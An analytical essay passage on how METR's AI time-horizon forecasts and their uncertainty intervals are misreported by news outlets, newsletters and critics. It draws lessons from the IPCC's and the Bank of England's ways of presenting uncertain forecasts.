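In February 2026, an article in *MIT Technology Review* called METR's chart the most misunderstood graph in AI. Sydney Von Arx of METR told the magazine that people were "reading too much into the graph". The journalist Derek Thompson quotes this remark in his own account of the misunderstandings. In a progress report, METR recommended the *MIT Technology Review* article as "particularly nuanced".

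Readers often ignore the interval around a single model's score. In his January 2026 note for METR, Kwa writes that many people overstate the precision of the measurements. His example is Claude Opus 4.5, whose horizon was four hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from one hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He thinks it makes little sense to care whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a 20% lead equals about a month of progress.

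The newsletter Natural20 described METR's original estimate of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 as "nearly two full work days" of expert labor. It then cited the top of the interval, 98 hours, as further cause for alarm but omitted the bottom. METR has since corrected the estimate to about 12 hours.

Critics complained in April 2026 that METR's chart cuts off the top of the error bar for Opus 4.6, which hides how wide the intervals are. They also objected that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet is plainly more capable. A METR researcher agreed that the intervals are large and that METR probably needs a better way to present them. But he pointed out that most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, which affects all the models together, so the differences between models are generally significant.

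The objection about overlap is weaker than it looks, because two estimates can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap. Hofman and colleagues list assuming otherwise among the known errors in reading error bars. The complaint about the cut-off bar is sound, because readers can't take account of a range that isn't on the chart.

### When the trend's interval becomes a forecast

A reader can also take the interval around the trend as the range in which the event will happen. Kwa and colleagues encourage this reading in METR's paper by calling their range a "confidence interval for the release date".

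The paper's abstract gives no range, only a prediction from the trend that AI will be able to automate many month-long tasks "within 5 years" if the results generalize to real software work. Five years from the paper's first publication is March 2030, a few months before the paper's 80% interval ends. So even if the trend holds, the interval implies a more than 10% chance that the milestone comes later than the abstract suggests.

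Popular accounts omit the range too. *AI Doubling Rate*, a page from an online course, lists a time horizon of 1,280 hours, or eight months of work, for July 2030. Extrapolating from o3's 110 minutes with METR's 95% interval for the doubling time gives about 450 to 5,200 hours by then, or from under three months of work to about two and a half years. This more than tenfold range reflects only uncertainty in the doubling time and assumes the trend doesn't change.

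Natural20 uses a doubling time of 123 days to predict that AI agents could handle tasks "taking humans weeks" by mid-2026, but its own figures don't support this. A horizon of 14.5 hours in February, doubling every 123 days, would reach about 33 hours by the end of June, less than one 40-hour work week. Reaching even two work weeks (80 hours) by then would take a starting horizon of about 35 hours, more than twice the reported score.

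Critics of the forecasts also simplify them. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) writes that, according to influential forecasts, AI systems next year "should be able to autonomously accomplish tasks that would take humans years". He links to *AI 2027*, whose forecasters gave median dates for a superhuman coder ranging from October 2027 to January 2032. His sentence reflects only the early end of that range.

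News reports often simplify the growth rate as well. In February 2026, Sky News wrote that AI was "getting twice as good" about every seven months. In November, Newsroom America wrote that METR's original plot had shown a doubling every four months. Neither gave a range. If a one-month horizon is two doublings away, a reader would calculate 14 months from the first report and eight from the second. Sky News also changed what doubles, because a model that can finish tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as good.

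Ord said in an interview that discarding the error bars is one of 14 mistakes he often sees in thinking about AI timelines. The summary published with the interview first gives his view that transformative AI is probably a decade away. His 80% range, from about three years to more than 100, appears much further down.

These texts suggest that the range often disappears before the forecast reaches most of its audience. A wider interval won't help readers who keep only the central date. None of the texts shows a reader carefully studying METR's interval and misunderstanding it.

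### What invites the error

When a chart extends its shaded band past the last data point, readers can easily mistake the band, which shows where the fitted line might run, for the range in which future models will fall. In the ten-model example, about 28% of new models released at the end of the record would fall outside a 95% confidence band for the line, even if the trend continued perfectly.

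A band or error bar looks the same whatever it measures. Hofman and colleagues cite a review of 2012 articles in *Nature Methods*, in which 49% of error bars showed the standard error of an average, 42% showed the standard deviation of individual results, and 5% had no explanation. With 100 observations, the standard deviation is ten times the standard error, so a reader who guesses wrong makes a large mistake.

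The term "confidence interval" can confuse readers because in ordinary English it sounds like a statement of how confident the forecaster is. Even people trained in statistics have trouble with it. In a study that Hofman and colleagues cite, researchers and graduate students endorsed, on average, more than half of a set of false statements about confidence intervals. The phrase "confidence interval for the date" adds to the confusion because it refers to an event, while the calculation is about a trend line.

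METR's warning about changes in the trend is in a caption, and people often share charts as images without their captions. The boulder experiment suggests that losing the caption matters, since the fuller caption removed much of the difference between the two groups. But it also shows that keeping the caption would not fully solve the problem.

METR could warn these readers on its web page, but as of September 2026, none of the 11 answers to questions there explained what an interval around a milestone date covers. The answers mainly addressed other misunderstandings. One covered whether an eight-hour horizon means that AI can automate all jobs, and another explained why METR fits an exponential curve.

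### Showing possible outcomes

Animated outcomes worked about as well as prediction intervals in the boulder game. For a milestone date, each frame could show one possible future, with its own growth rate, scatter and changes of pace, and mark the date when a model crosses the threshold. The simulation would have to include changes of pace, which METR's bootstrap does not include.

A static alternative is the *quantile dotplot*, which shows a forecast as a set of equally likely outcomes. Hofman and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Fernandes and colleagues, which found that these plots improved people's decisions about catching a bus. A bus's uncertain arrival time is much more like a milestone date than a boulder's sliding distance is, although bus riders can learn from hundreds of earlier arrivals.

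In the ten-model example with possible changes of pace, a plot of 20 dots would have 4 dots before 2.5 years, 12 between 2.5 and 4.3 years, none between 4.3 and 5 years, and 4 after 5 years. A reader could see from the plot that a slowdown would produce a separate cluster of late dates, which a single band from 1.8 to 7.5 years does not show.

Soyer and Hogarth recommend giving readers a simulation they can run, and the AI Futures Project provides one. A simulation helps people who want to test their own assumptions, but not the much larger number who see only a screenshot.

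### Two institutions that publish uncertain forecasts

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) faced a similar problem in its Fifth Assessment Report of 2013. It calculated the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of projections from many climate models. That range contains 90% of the model results, but the models share assumptions and may all be wrong in the same way. The IPCC therefore kept the range but gave it a lower probability, calling it "likely", which on its scale means at least 66%.

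If the errors are roughly normal, treating a 90% range as a 66% range makes the implied distribution about 1.7 times as wide. In the ten-model example, the confidence interval for the line runs from 2.4 to 4.3 years. If surprises last, as in the random walk, the chance that the crossing falls in that range is only about 57%. A forecaster could therefore publish the same two dates and say that the crossing has a little better than even odds of falling between them.

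The IPCC also published a separate range for each path of future emissions. The likely warming by the end of the century, compared with 1986–2005, was 0.3 to 1.7°C with strong cuts in emissions and 2.6 to 4.8°C with very high emissions. The IPCC gave these paths no probabilities, so each range was conditional on its path, and showing the ranges side by side made that hard to miss. An AI forecaster could likewise publish a separate range for each of two or three growth rates.

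David Budescu and colleagues found that people often interpret the IPCC's probability terms, such as "likely", less strongly than the IPCC defines them, and that printing the numbers next to the words helps. A milestone forecast should therefore give the percentage.

The Bank of England included judgment in the range itself. In 1996 it began to publish inflation forecasts as *fan charts*, in which shaded bands spread out from the latest data. The Bank bases the fan's width on its past forecast errors, and its policy committee can widen the fan or tilt it to one side if the risks seem unusual. The Bank explains the bands as frequencies, saying that if the same economic circumstances arose 100 times, the committee would expect inflation to be inside the fan 90 times.

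This procedure combines the past-error method with the kind of adjustment Lifland makes to his simulation. AI forecasters have few past errors to start from, so the width of their intervals would depend more on judgment. Fan charts are still conditional, since the Bank's forecasts assume a particular path for interest rates.

It isn't clear that the public learned much from the Bank of England's fan charts. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting in 2024 and recommended dropping them, partly because they received little public attention. He preferred to explain risks through alternative scenarios. Even when a band is well constructed, readers still have to work out why it is wide.

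### Naming what the range includes

A forecaster can help by listing each source of uncertainty and saying whether the interval includes it. In its March 2026 note, METR did this for time horizons with a table that describes each source, estimates its size and shows what the current intervals cover. For example, the intervals include uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often a factor of two in each direction. METR could publish a similar table for milestone dates, with a row for changes in the growth rate.

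Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots, which show whether the measure is working as intended. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues has an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics. These plots are useful to specialists, but a reader who sees a date in a news story needs the main limits in the same sentence as the date.

The size of an omission matters too. Naam calculates that, at an 80% success rate, horizons estimated from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the one in OpenAI's data on its own research work. That gap is about five doublings, or 18 months at the current rate. The delay would be longer if real-world horizons are growing more slowly, as Naam finds for OpenAI between June and October. A one-year interval for the benchmark date could easily exclude the date that matters to an employer.

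The order of a sentence affects what people keep when they shorten it. A condition at the start, like the one in METR's paper, is easy to cut off. Cotra also put her condition first, but she made it part of the claim. Her subtitle begins "If acceleration compounds" and says what the extrapolation "implies". A forecaster who has both a conditional range and a full one can protect readers better by giving the full one first, so that anyone who copies only the first half repeats the wider range.

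For the ten-model example, a sentence that follows this advice would be:

> There is a 95% chance that typical new AI models will first reach a 167-hour time horizon between 1.8 and 7.5 years from now. This range allows for scatter between models and the forecaster's own odds of faster or slower growth, but not for errors in the human task times or the lag between these tasks and real jobs. If growth continues at its present pace, the trend line will reach 167 hours in 2.4 to 4.3 years (95% confidence interval for the line only).
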